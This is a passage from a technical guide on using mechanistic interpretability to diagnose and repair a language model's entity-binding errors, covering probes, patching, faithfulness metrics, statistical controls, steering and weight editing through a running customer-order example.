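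### A protocol for the new model

1. **Repeat the behavioural test with identical prompts and scoring.** If the new model no longer makes the error, the old diagnosis has nothing left to explain. Small differences in setup may matter a great deal. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of Mary-and-John prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%.
2. **Locate the site afresh** by patching, since the layer where retrieval begins differed between the nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested.
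3. **Refit the probe** on the new model's activations and score it on the new model's errors.
4. **Rerun the decisive intervention.** For Karen, this is the copy from a failing run into a different list, which shows whether the position signal has slipped in the new model too.
5. **Compare the result with several random controls.** Xu's first random set of heads in OLMo happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, which made the 32-point loss from the S-inhibition heads look infinitely larger than chance. Over ten random sets, the average was a loss of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3.
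6. **Repeat the checks after every model update.** For a fine-tuned version, the engineer can try the old site first and search again only if the effect has shrunk.

An intervention may fail only because the code is broken. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested their code by pushing the final layer's activations directly toward the right answer, which repaired at least 99% of failures. If a similar test does nothing in the new model, the engineer should look for a bug before concluding that the model works differently.

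The prompts have to stay fixed because the effect of different wording can be mistaken for a difference between models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an entity-binding circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one set of prompts had a faithfulness of only 39% on a second set. A circuit found in the same model with the second set reached 93% on that set. This was one of the worst pairs of prompt sets.

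Results from different models should also be analyzed separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between two properties of circuits when it pooled five models, but the correlations within individual models averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation mostly reflected differences in model size.

### When only the answers are visible

With a closed model, the engineer can carry out only the first step. As Ravulapalli and colleagues note, one can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model lacked the link or failed to use it. The engineer also can't trace the error to a layer or a head. But if an explanation found in an open model predicts an unusual pattern of errors, the engineer can look for that pattern in the closed model.

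How much a match should count depends on how likely it would be without the proposed mechanism:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | mechanism) / P(result | no such mechanism)

In the cancellation test, Karen and Peter both ordered a lamp. Suppose the closed model wrongly drops Peter's lamp in 40% of lists after "Cancel the lamp for Karen" but in only 3% after "For Karen, cancel the lamp" (invented figures). The engineer judges this pattern five times as likely if the model uses a removal tag that ignores the customer than if it doesn't. If the engineer began with even odds that the model uses such a tag, the odds are now 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The factor of five is a guess, because nobody can list every other mechanism that might produce the same pattern.

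If several open models from different families show both the pattern and the mechanism, that is stronger evidence about the closed model. But they are not a random sample, because researchers choose models they can download and afford to run. Trott also notes that the field has not clearly defined what a representative sample of language models would be.

The engineer can report that the closed model makes the errors this mechanism would produce. That is enough to justify a regression test or a change of wording, but it doesn't show that the closed model contains the mechanism.

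### Larger models, written reasoning and tools

Shao and colleagues note that most circuit studies stop at around 8 billion parameters. Some of the work on binding goes further.

| Finding | Families | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same box circuit after fine-tuning (Prakash and colleagues) | Llama | 7 billion |
| Swaps applied at retrieval (Oh and Demberg) | Gemma, Llama | 3 to 12 billion |
| Unused links (Ravulapalli and colleagues) | Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Qwen and others | 410 million to 14 billion |
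| Removal tag (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*) | CodeLlama, Llama | 13 and 70 billion |
| Three retrieval mechanisms (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Gemma, Qwen, Llama | 2 to 72 billion |

The largest is Llama-3.1-405B, where the lookback study found its main pattern. None of these studies looked inside a leading model of late 2026.

A larger model may have the same mechanism as a smaller one and still avoid the error, as Llama-3.1-70B did when the text described a removed object being put back. So the engineer can't assume that a fault found in a small model will be worse or better in a larger one.

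Written reasoning changes the task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* cites several studies in which reasoning step by step let models move computation out of their layers and into the text. If a model first copies out "Karen: lamp", the final answer needs only a short lookup in the model's own text. The long search through 20 customers happens earlier, when the model copies that line, so the engineer should patch there.

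When a model uses a database tool, the search may happen outside the model. The model could still request Louis's record instead of Karen's, in which case the engineer should compare the logits for the two names at the point where the model writes the request. It could also pick the wrong row from a result that lists several customers. Here the model is again reading a list, so the original tests apply to the tool's output.

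## Testing the explanation before relying on it

In the engineer's explanation for errors like Karen's, the signal that should point to line 11 points to line 12 instead, and two attention heads at the last "Karen" carry that faulty signal. Before the shop acts on this explanation, the engineer should check which claims the evidence supports, because a probe, a patch and a test on new lists each support a different one.

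### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | In Karen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe reads the information on new inputs and does much worse on a random network. | A probe reads "line 12" from the last token. |
| Causally relevant | Changing the activation changes the answer as predicted. | Copying the activation into another list produces the product on that list's line 12. |
| Sufficient | The behaviour survives when the engineer replaces everything outside the proposed parts. | The proposed heads alone still give "clock" on the failing list and "lamp" on the working one. |
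| Necessary | The behaviour disappears when the engineer disables the proposed parts. | Correcting the signal in those heads removes the error. |
| General | All of this holds on inputs that played no part in the search. | It works with new names, products and layouts. |

The claims get broader down the table, but a part can be sufficient without being necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is enough to produce the right output, so neither is necessary. Someone who disabled only A would see no change and might conclude that A does nothing.

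It is easy to make a claim that the test doesn't support, for example by reporting a successful probe as evidence that the model computes something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as one of four ways in which explanations fail. The others are noisy estimates, explanations too simple to fit the model, and several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Collecting more data mainly helps with noisy estimates.

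### Faithfulness

Researchers usually score sufficiency as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a score on the same prompts, such as accuracy. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it matches the full model. For the box-swap circuit that Oh and Demberg found in Gemma-2-9B, with random sets of 38 heads as the baseline, the calculation is

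(0.89 − 0.34) / (1.00 − 0.34) = 0.83

With a baseline of zero, the score would be 0.89. The difference is small for a good circuit, but a zero baseline makes bad circuits look better than they are, since a random set of heads would then score 0.34.

Here the choice of metric matters more. By the right object's logit lead over the others (8.87 for the full model, 2.76 for the circuit and −0.57 for random heads), the faithfulness is only 0.35. The same calculation for all four of Oh and Demberg's models looks like this:

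| Model | Faithfulness by accuracy | Faithfulness by logit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The Llama-3.2-3B circuit matches the full model's accuracy of 71%, but the right object's lead is 2.32 in the circuit and only 0.84 in the full model, so heads outside the circuit apparently reduce that lead. An engineer would want to find those heads, but the circuit leaves them out. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the circuit and the model make the same errors. Two systems that are each right on 71% of prompts could both be right on as few as 42%, so the engineer should compare their answers prompt by prompt.

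Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the parts that help a model do a task, and to reproduce whatever the model does, mistakes included. Their benchmark has a separate metric for each. Both use circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, and f is its faithfulness, measured against a baseline model whose components are all replaced. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the method finds helpful parts. A CMD (circuit-model distance) near 0 means the circuits behave like the model, which makes CMD the metric to use for debugging. For example, a faithfulness of 1.90 would raise CPR but count as an error of 0.90 under CMD.

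Faithfulness also depends on the *ablation*, meaning what replaces the parts outside the circuit. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 if B is fixed at 0, because the output still copies the input. If B is fixed at 1, the faithfulness is 0 because the output is always 1.

Real models show a similar sensitivity. Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. CMD was 0.03 when the search replaced activations with those from a counterfactual input, but 0.29 when it used averages. They scored every circuit with counterfactual replacements, which favours circuits found the same way. The gap shows that a circuit found under one ablation can fail under another, but it doesn't prove that averages are worse.

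### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still miss a part of the model that does the same job. Wang and colleagues' test for *completeness* disables the same set of parts K in the circuit C and in the full model M, then compares their performance F:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In a complete circuit, this gap is small for every K. The circuit that contains only A fails the test because, with A disabled, it always outputs 0, while the full network still copies the input through B. An engineer who repaired only one of two such routes in a language model might find that the error remained.

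A circuit of 38 heads has about 275 billion subsets, too many to test, so researchers search for ones that produce a large gap. Wang and colleagues found such subsets for their GPT-2 circuit. A search that finds none is only moderate evidence that the circuit is complete.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Oh and Demberg tested each head v with the formula

contribution of v = (F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)) / F(C without K and v)

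K is a set of other heads in the circuit. Disabling these heads first can reveal the role of a head they would otherwise back up. Pruning by this rule reduced up to 145 heads to the final 38.

The 1% threshold is close to the noise, because one percentage point of accuracy on 300 examples is three answers. F, as defined, also uses the same 300 examples for pruning and for the final score, so the circuit's 89% may be slightly too high.

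Pruning can also remove heads that have a role, so a head's absence from a minimal circuit is weak evidence that it does nothing. In Gemma-2-9B, pruning eliminated an entire fifth group of heads, which apparently passed on which box is which. Eight heads of this type survived pruning in Gemma-3-12B and one in Llama-3.1-8B. Oh and Demberg suggest that in Gemma-2-9B other heads may carry this information, or that it is already in the residual stream.

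### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results for neural networks. Its first example is a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

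The remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper used 100 copies in each of three experiments:

- **Positive or negative reviews.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random copies.
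- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations of places.** Here the random copies of Pythia-160M kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end.

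BERT could still have the information despite the first two results. Much of it is already in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can beat a random guess even if the trained layers computed nothing. Control tasks are meant to catch a different problem, probes that memorise.

For Karen's list, the engineer should keep the trained word vectors and randomise the layers. The vector at the last token might still contain traces of all 20 products, but it shouldn't indicate which one is Karen's, so the probe should score near 5%. If it scores 20%, that is the baseline for judging the probe on the trained model.

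Interventions need controls too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuit searches and interchange interventions produced convincing explanations of random networks.

### Testing hundreds of heads

Suppose the engineer tests all 672 heads of Gemma-2-9B and counts a head as important if p is below 0.05. Even if none of the heads matters, about 34 will pass by chance. Testing each head at four tokens with three metrics raises the number of tests to 8,064 and the number of false positives to about 400.

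A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00007 for 672 heads. Reaching that level would take more than 13,000 random copies under the formula for p above. Searching on half of the lists, then using the other half to retest only the heads that passed, takes less computation. About two of 34 false positives would pass again.

### Several explanations can fit

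These tests can't always distinguish a false explanation from the true one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for matches. Both algorithms matched, in 159 ways altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

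As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity.

These counts exaggerate the practical problem. Many of the circuits must overlap heavily, and a tiny network trained on a single logic gate has a lot of unused capacity. A language model might have fewer alternative circuits, though Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that this would need evidence. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

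Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always identify the right circuit. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuits {A} and {B} are equally small and equally faithful. Intervening on the nodes can separate the candidates. If the engineer sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0 and {A, B} predicts 1, so {B} is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way.

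The engineer can do the same with Karen. By patching in the activation at "clock" from a run with another name on line 11, the engineer can distinguish a slipped position signal from a match with the previous-entity slot. If no available experiment can distinguish two explanations, the engineer should report both, though the difference may not matter if they lead to the same repair.

### Patches that create a new route

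A patch can change the answer in exactly the predicted way without touching the mechanism the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a patch replaces only one direction within an activation:

h_new = h + (p′ − p) v

Here v is a vector of length 1, and p and p′ measure how far the activations extend along it in the original run and the other run, respectively.

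Their toy network simply copies its input x to its output y, through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is 0 for every input. If the input is 1, then h = (1, 0, 1). Patching from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch never changes the third unit. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second.

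The MLPs in transformers have many internal directions that don't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 internal values, which a matrix reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of the independent directions have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that encodes which name came first in the Mary-and-John task. They trained a direction with distributed alignment search and measured the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

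| Patch at the last token | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its unconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer, so the large effect of patching one direction inside it is suspicious. Most of that effect also vanished when the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output was removed. A direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and still removed 127.5% of the logit difference after a similar subtraction. An engineer who trains a direction on Karen's lists can run the same two checks in a few minutes.

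Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They also argue, in Méloux and colleagues' summary, that an explanation is still useful if it can be used to predict and control the model.

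The toy network gives this objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden units turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one, so the distinction there is artificial. But in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, like an MLP and the residual stream.

For the shop, the answer depends on whether the purpose is to fix the error or explain it. A direction that reliably changes "clock" to "lamp" may be a good repair even if the model never used it, but its success wouldn't be evidence about why the model said "clock".

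### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

An average IIA of 60% could mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a four-step method for finding out which:

1. Choose a task that the model does well and keep only the inputs it answers correctly.
2. Find the place in the model that best matches the proposed explanation.
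3. Copy the activation there between pairs of inputs, in both directions. Connect two inputs if both copies give the predicted answer, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group.

One test was of entity binding in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model was given lists of ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and correctly answered more than 98% of questions like "Who filled a cup?" The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list.

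The explanation looks poor across all pairs, since only 24% were connected. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three positions and the last one, while questions about positions four to nine mostly fell outside it. This agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found by checking each position separately.

A simple rule based on those four positions picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier using the model's internal features reached 98%. The internal features must therefore carry some information, beyond position, about where the explanation holds.

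The method can also suggest what an explanation is missing. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R", and one location seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. But "P and Q" was false in all the inputs that this explanation fit well, so the final answer was the same as R, and the location probably held only R.

Li and colleagues' first step is to keep only correct answers, so that they don't blame the explanation for the model's mistakes. This is a problem for debugging because, on the shop's lists, it would discard the 29% of cases that the engineer is trying to explain. An explanation could then hold for every remaining input and still be wrong about all the errors.

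A model can still answer correctly on inputs that the explanation covers poorly. Gemma answered almost every question about the middle of the list correctly, presumably by using mechanisms other than position.

An engineer could adapt the method by including the runs where the model fails and predicting the effect of copying from them too. If the slipped-position explanation is right, the activation copied from a failing list points to line 12, so the model should answer with whatever is on line 12 of the second list. The engineer would then report IIA separately for copies from correct runs and copies from failing ones. Nobody seems to have tested this version. With only 34 errors, it could show whether the explanation usually holds for them, but it could hardly show which kinds of error the explanation fits.

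### What the benchmarks found

Different teams usually test their methods on different tasks, so Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods on the same models, prompts and metrics. For finding circuits, the best method overall was a version of attribution patching that calculates gradients at several points between the two inputs instead of one. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits it found had a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 in four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, their CMD was 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

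Exact patching did surprisingly badly on some tests. It had the lowest (best) CMD for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of changing several together. An approximation run on many prompts may therefore be better than exact patching on a few.

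The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a piece of information. One hypothesis, which resembles the lookback mechanism, is that the model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right option and then fetching its letter. Distributed alignment search found a signal for that position with an IIA of 84% to 100% at the best layer, depending on the model and question set. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, did no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions. But this part of the benchmark also excludes every example that the model gets wrong.

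*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in finding circuits. Two ideas worked well. One was to combine the scores of several methods, and the other was to discard connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the training prompts. No method was best on every metric. The engineer can easily apply the second idea by resampling the customer lists many times and dropping any head that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

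One team added non-linear steps to the training of distributed alignment search, a method for locating information in a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls. A good control here would be to run the method on a model with random layers. If it also finds "country" there, we learn little about Llama from the 12-point gain.

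### How much testing is enough

The amount of testing should depend on what the shop plans to do with the explanation. A wrong explanation does little harm if the shop only uses it to decide where to look next, so running every test on every explanation would waste time. Each row of this checklist adds to the rows above it, except that the monitor's tests are needed only if the repair or the report relies on a probe.

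| Planned use | Tests to run first |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to examine next | Record how many heads, layers and metrics the search covered. |
| Changing the prompt or adding regression tests | Compare the outputs on new lists, with a similar change that shouldn't help as a control. |
| Running a monitor that flags doubtful answers | Score the probe on new errors. Compare it with random layers or shuffled labels, and with a simpler warning sign such as entropy. |
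| Changing the model's activations or weights | Repeat the intervention on new failures. Compare it with several random heads or directions, and check for side effects. |
| Telling a customer or an auditor what caused the error | Test the explanation on the errors themselves, restoring failing runs and breaking working ones. Patch whole components as well as directions, search for missing routes, and run an experiment that separates the explanation from its strongest rival. |

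Most of these controls take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its random comparisons require no retraining and at most one extra model run each, and that the engineer can estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations.

Uncertainty can limit what the shop can claim. In Karen's case, restoring the activation at the last "Karen" repaired 21 of the 34 errors, or 62%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 76%. The engineer can tell an auditor that a fault at or before that point causes many of the next-line errors, but would need more failing lists before saying "most".

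## Correcting the error

After diagnosing an error, the engineer can try to correct the model's answer by changing the prompt, the activations, particular attention heads or the weights. The table covers the case where the diagnosis for Karen is a position signal that has shifted to line 12.

| Change | What the diagnosis contributes | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Reword or shorten the prompt | A reason to try shorter lists, or to repeat lines near the question | Other instructions in the same prompt |
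| Steer the activations | The layer, the token and the direction | Right answers, if the steering also acts on them |
| Strengthen, weaken or redirect heads | Which heads, and whether they help or harm | Other tasks that use the same heads |
| Edit the weights directly | Which matrices to try | The same tasks, for everyone who uses that copy of the model |
| Fine-tune | Which kinds of list to train on | Unrelated abilities, and probes fitted to the old weights |

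The engineer can change the prompt or fine-tune the model with little help from the diagnosis. The behavioural tests already showed that the model is right 99% of the time with five customers, which is reason enough to try shorter lists, and the engineer's script can supply the examples for fine-tuning.

Adjusting heads depends much more on the diagnosis. Strengthening heads helps when they already push the output towards the right answer, as it did when Rai and colleagues corrected bracket errors. Strengthening Karen's two suspect heads wouldn't help, because they carry the faulty signal.

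Some of these repairs are equivalent. Multiplying a head's output by 1.9 has the same effect as multiplying its output matrix by 1.9, so the engineer can build that repair into the weights. Similarly, *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes editing the vector that an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream as equivalent to steering only when the neuron is active. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train the benefit of steering into the weights, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

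### Redirecting four heads in GPT-2

The best-known successful repair was made to GPT-2 medium, which was already an old model at the time. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave the model short texts about three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. After one worked example, the model always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one in only 49.6% of 1,000 cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

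They traced the circuit for this task and compared it with the Mary-and-John circuit in the same model. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same. The circuit for this task lacked the step that rules out wrong candidates. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head perform that step on Mary-and-John prompts. On the colour prompts, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong, and the negative mover head attended mostly to the first token of the text, where it probably does nothing.

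So Merullo and colleagues forced each of these four heads to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% and no right answer became wrong, so the change repaired 441 of 504 errors. Accuracy was 78.1% when they redirected only the negative mover head and 81.5% when they redirected only the inhibition heads.

Someone has to know the right answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at both wrong colours comes close to giving the model the answer. Its 78.1% is therefore weak evidence about the cause of the errors. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads, which copy a candidate to the output. After the change, the movers paid less attention to the wrong colours and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled, as expected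 from the Mary-and-John circuit.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for the diagnosis but only a proof of concept for the repair, which is also how Merullo and colleagues describe it. The shop could use a probe to choose the target for Karen's heads, but the repair would then be wrong whenever the probe was.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't direct the inhibition heads itself because the question's object may reach the last token too late. The heads that bring it there are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. *Talking Heads* (2024) followed up with a task in which a text lists some objects and repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The inhibition heads were highly active, and the study attributes the model's failures on longer lists to this mechanism's limited capacity. If the shop's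 model has a similar limit, shortening the list would help more than redirecting heads.

### Four methods on clinical cases

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest unsuccessful attempt to correct errors. Of its 400 short clinical cases, 144 contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

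They then tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. The first used Steerling-8B, a model built so that its computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, which people can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. The table shows the best result for each, with random concepts as a control for the first.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
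| Changing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing towards detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing towards detected hazards, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect internal knowledge that current methods can't reliably turn into right answers, and they suggest that inference-time steering may be fundamentally limited. The concept result does count against that method, because random concepts did about as well and the hazard concepts worked best when turned off, which should have made the model flag fewer hazards.

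But the gap between the probe and the model's answers is smaller than it looks. The probe's 98 is an AUROC and the model's 45 is the percentage of hazards it detected, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. The probe's accuracy was 96%, compared with 70% for the model. The model's score also depends on a list of keywords, which matched "contact your provider" but not advice to contact *the patient's* provider. With a better list, Qwen detected 73% of the hazards, so about 40 of the 79 errors that the team was trying to fix were probably not errors.

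The way the team assembled the cases may also have raised the probe's score. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the benign cases, for an AUROC of about 83%. Basu and colleagues mention the small number of real hazards as a limitation, but they don't test whether the probe detects the source.

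Still, the source can't explain the whole result. The physician wrote both cases in 24% of the hazard–benign pairs used to compute the AUROC. Even if the probe ranked every other pair correctly, it would have to rank about 93% of these same-physician pairs correctly to reach 98.2%.

A more serious problem is that the AUROC was already 96.4% at the earliest layer. The words of each case probably reveal most of the answer before the model has processed them much. A probe can then succeed even if the later layers never identify the case as dangerous. In that case, the model would have little hidden knowledge for steering to bring out. Running the probe on a copy of Qwen with random layers would help settle this.

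The sparse autoencoder was unlikely to work because Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 features on only 62,662 token activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four per feature. Its activations were also not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active at each token. They acknowledge that training on more text might isolate the hazard features better, and they attribute the complete lack of effect to later layers compensating for the change. A fault in the code is also possible, because replacing a residual stream with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers. They report no test on a behaviour that steering is known to change, which could have ruled out such a fault.

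The two methods that pushed Qwen's activations are nearly the same intervention, applied one layer apart. In both, the direction is the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. The net gain was still growing at the strongest push tested, so this method may be able to fix more than 24%. But the direction seems to have been computed from the same cases it was tested on, which would make the result look better than it is. Computing time also ran out before a random direction could be tested at that strength. At half the strength, a random direction fixed 3 cases and lost 9.

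The counts cover only hazards, so they leave out false alarms. Steering that made the model call everything urgent would fix all 79 misses and lose none of the 65 detections. The study is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that an error is easy to fix, but weak evidence for a fundamental limit on steering.

A better-controlled study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), also found no gain. It looked at medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 ways of steering reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 questions, although steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the runs Liu examined closely. The same setup could steer refusals, so the code was evidently working.

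Removing the error direction from the activations fixed 131 answers and broke 177, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu suggests that the error direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer at all. A small trained network that adjusted the activations non-linearly did better, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. However, Liu's probe was weak, identifying these errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common label.

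Binding errors may be easier to repair than medical errors because the right answer is a specific word in the prompt. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered the models towards the word their probe identified, accuracy rose in all eight. But *Steering off Course* (2025), which tested steering methods more widely, found no improvement in many models and worse results in some.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

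Direct weight editing is mostly used to change facts that a model learned in training, such as the city where a landmark stands. One mainstream approach, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), is to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. Weight editing is poorly suited to Karen's order, which exists only in the prompt. An edit that made the model associate Karen with lamps would cause a new error as soon as she ordered something else.

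Research on editing models still matters to the shop, because it tests whether locating a computation shows where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to find where the information was. They also rewrote the fact at different layers with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP matrix.

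The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The gain was small partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. But across other editing methods and goals, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues' explanation for their result is that every layer writes to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes. Tracing shows where the information is when the model runs normally, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change would have the most effect. They tested only short English prompts about facts, on models no larger than GPT-J, so their result may not hold for binding.

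A successful edit doesn't prove that the behavior is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple steering vector, heads chosen by probes did much better than random ones. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well as the probe-chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices in every layer. When they edited single heads chosen at random, five of the 24 they tried were enough on their own.

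In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that the kind of localisation matters. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they separated the MLP layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output mostly find the later components, and editing those was often no better than training the whole model.

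Edits to the lookup layers lasted better. When the researchers switched from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions, models edited in these layers gave the new sport more often than models edited at other sites, by over 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. About 20% of that half returned after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by output tracing. The advantage was much smaller when the researchers edited the facts about every athlete in a sport at once.

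These findings are compatible. Edits at many sites can produce the desired answer to the original prompt, but fewer of them work when the format changes. The engineer should therefore try several sites, including random ones, and compare them on reworded questions. "Who ordered the lamp?" would be a good test for a repair developed on "What did Karen order?"

### Steering only when it is likely to help

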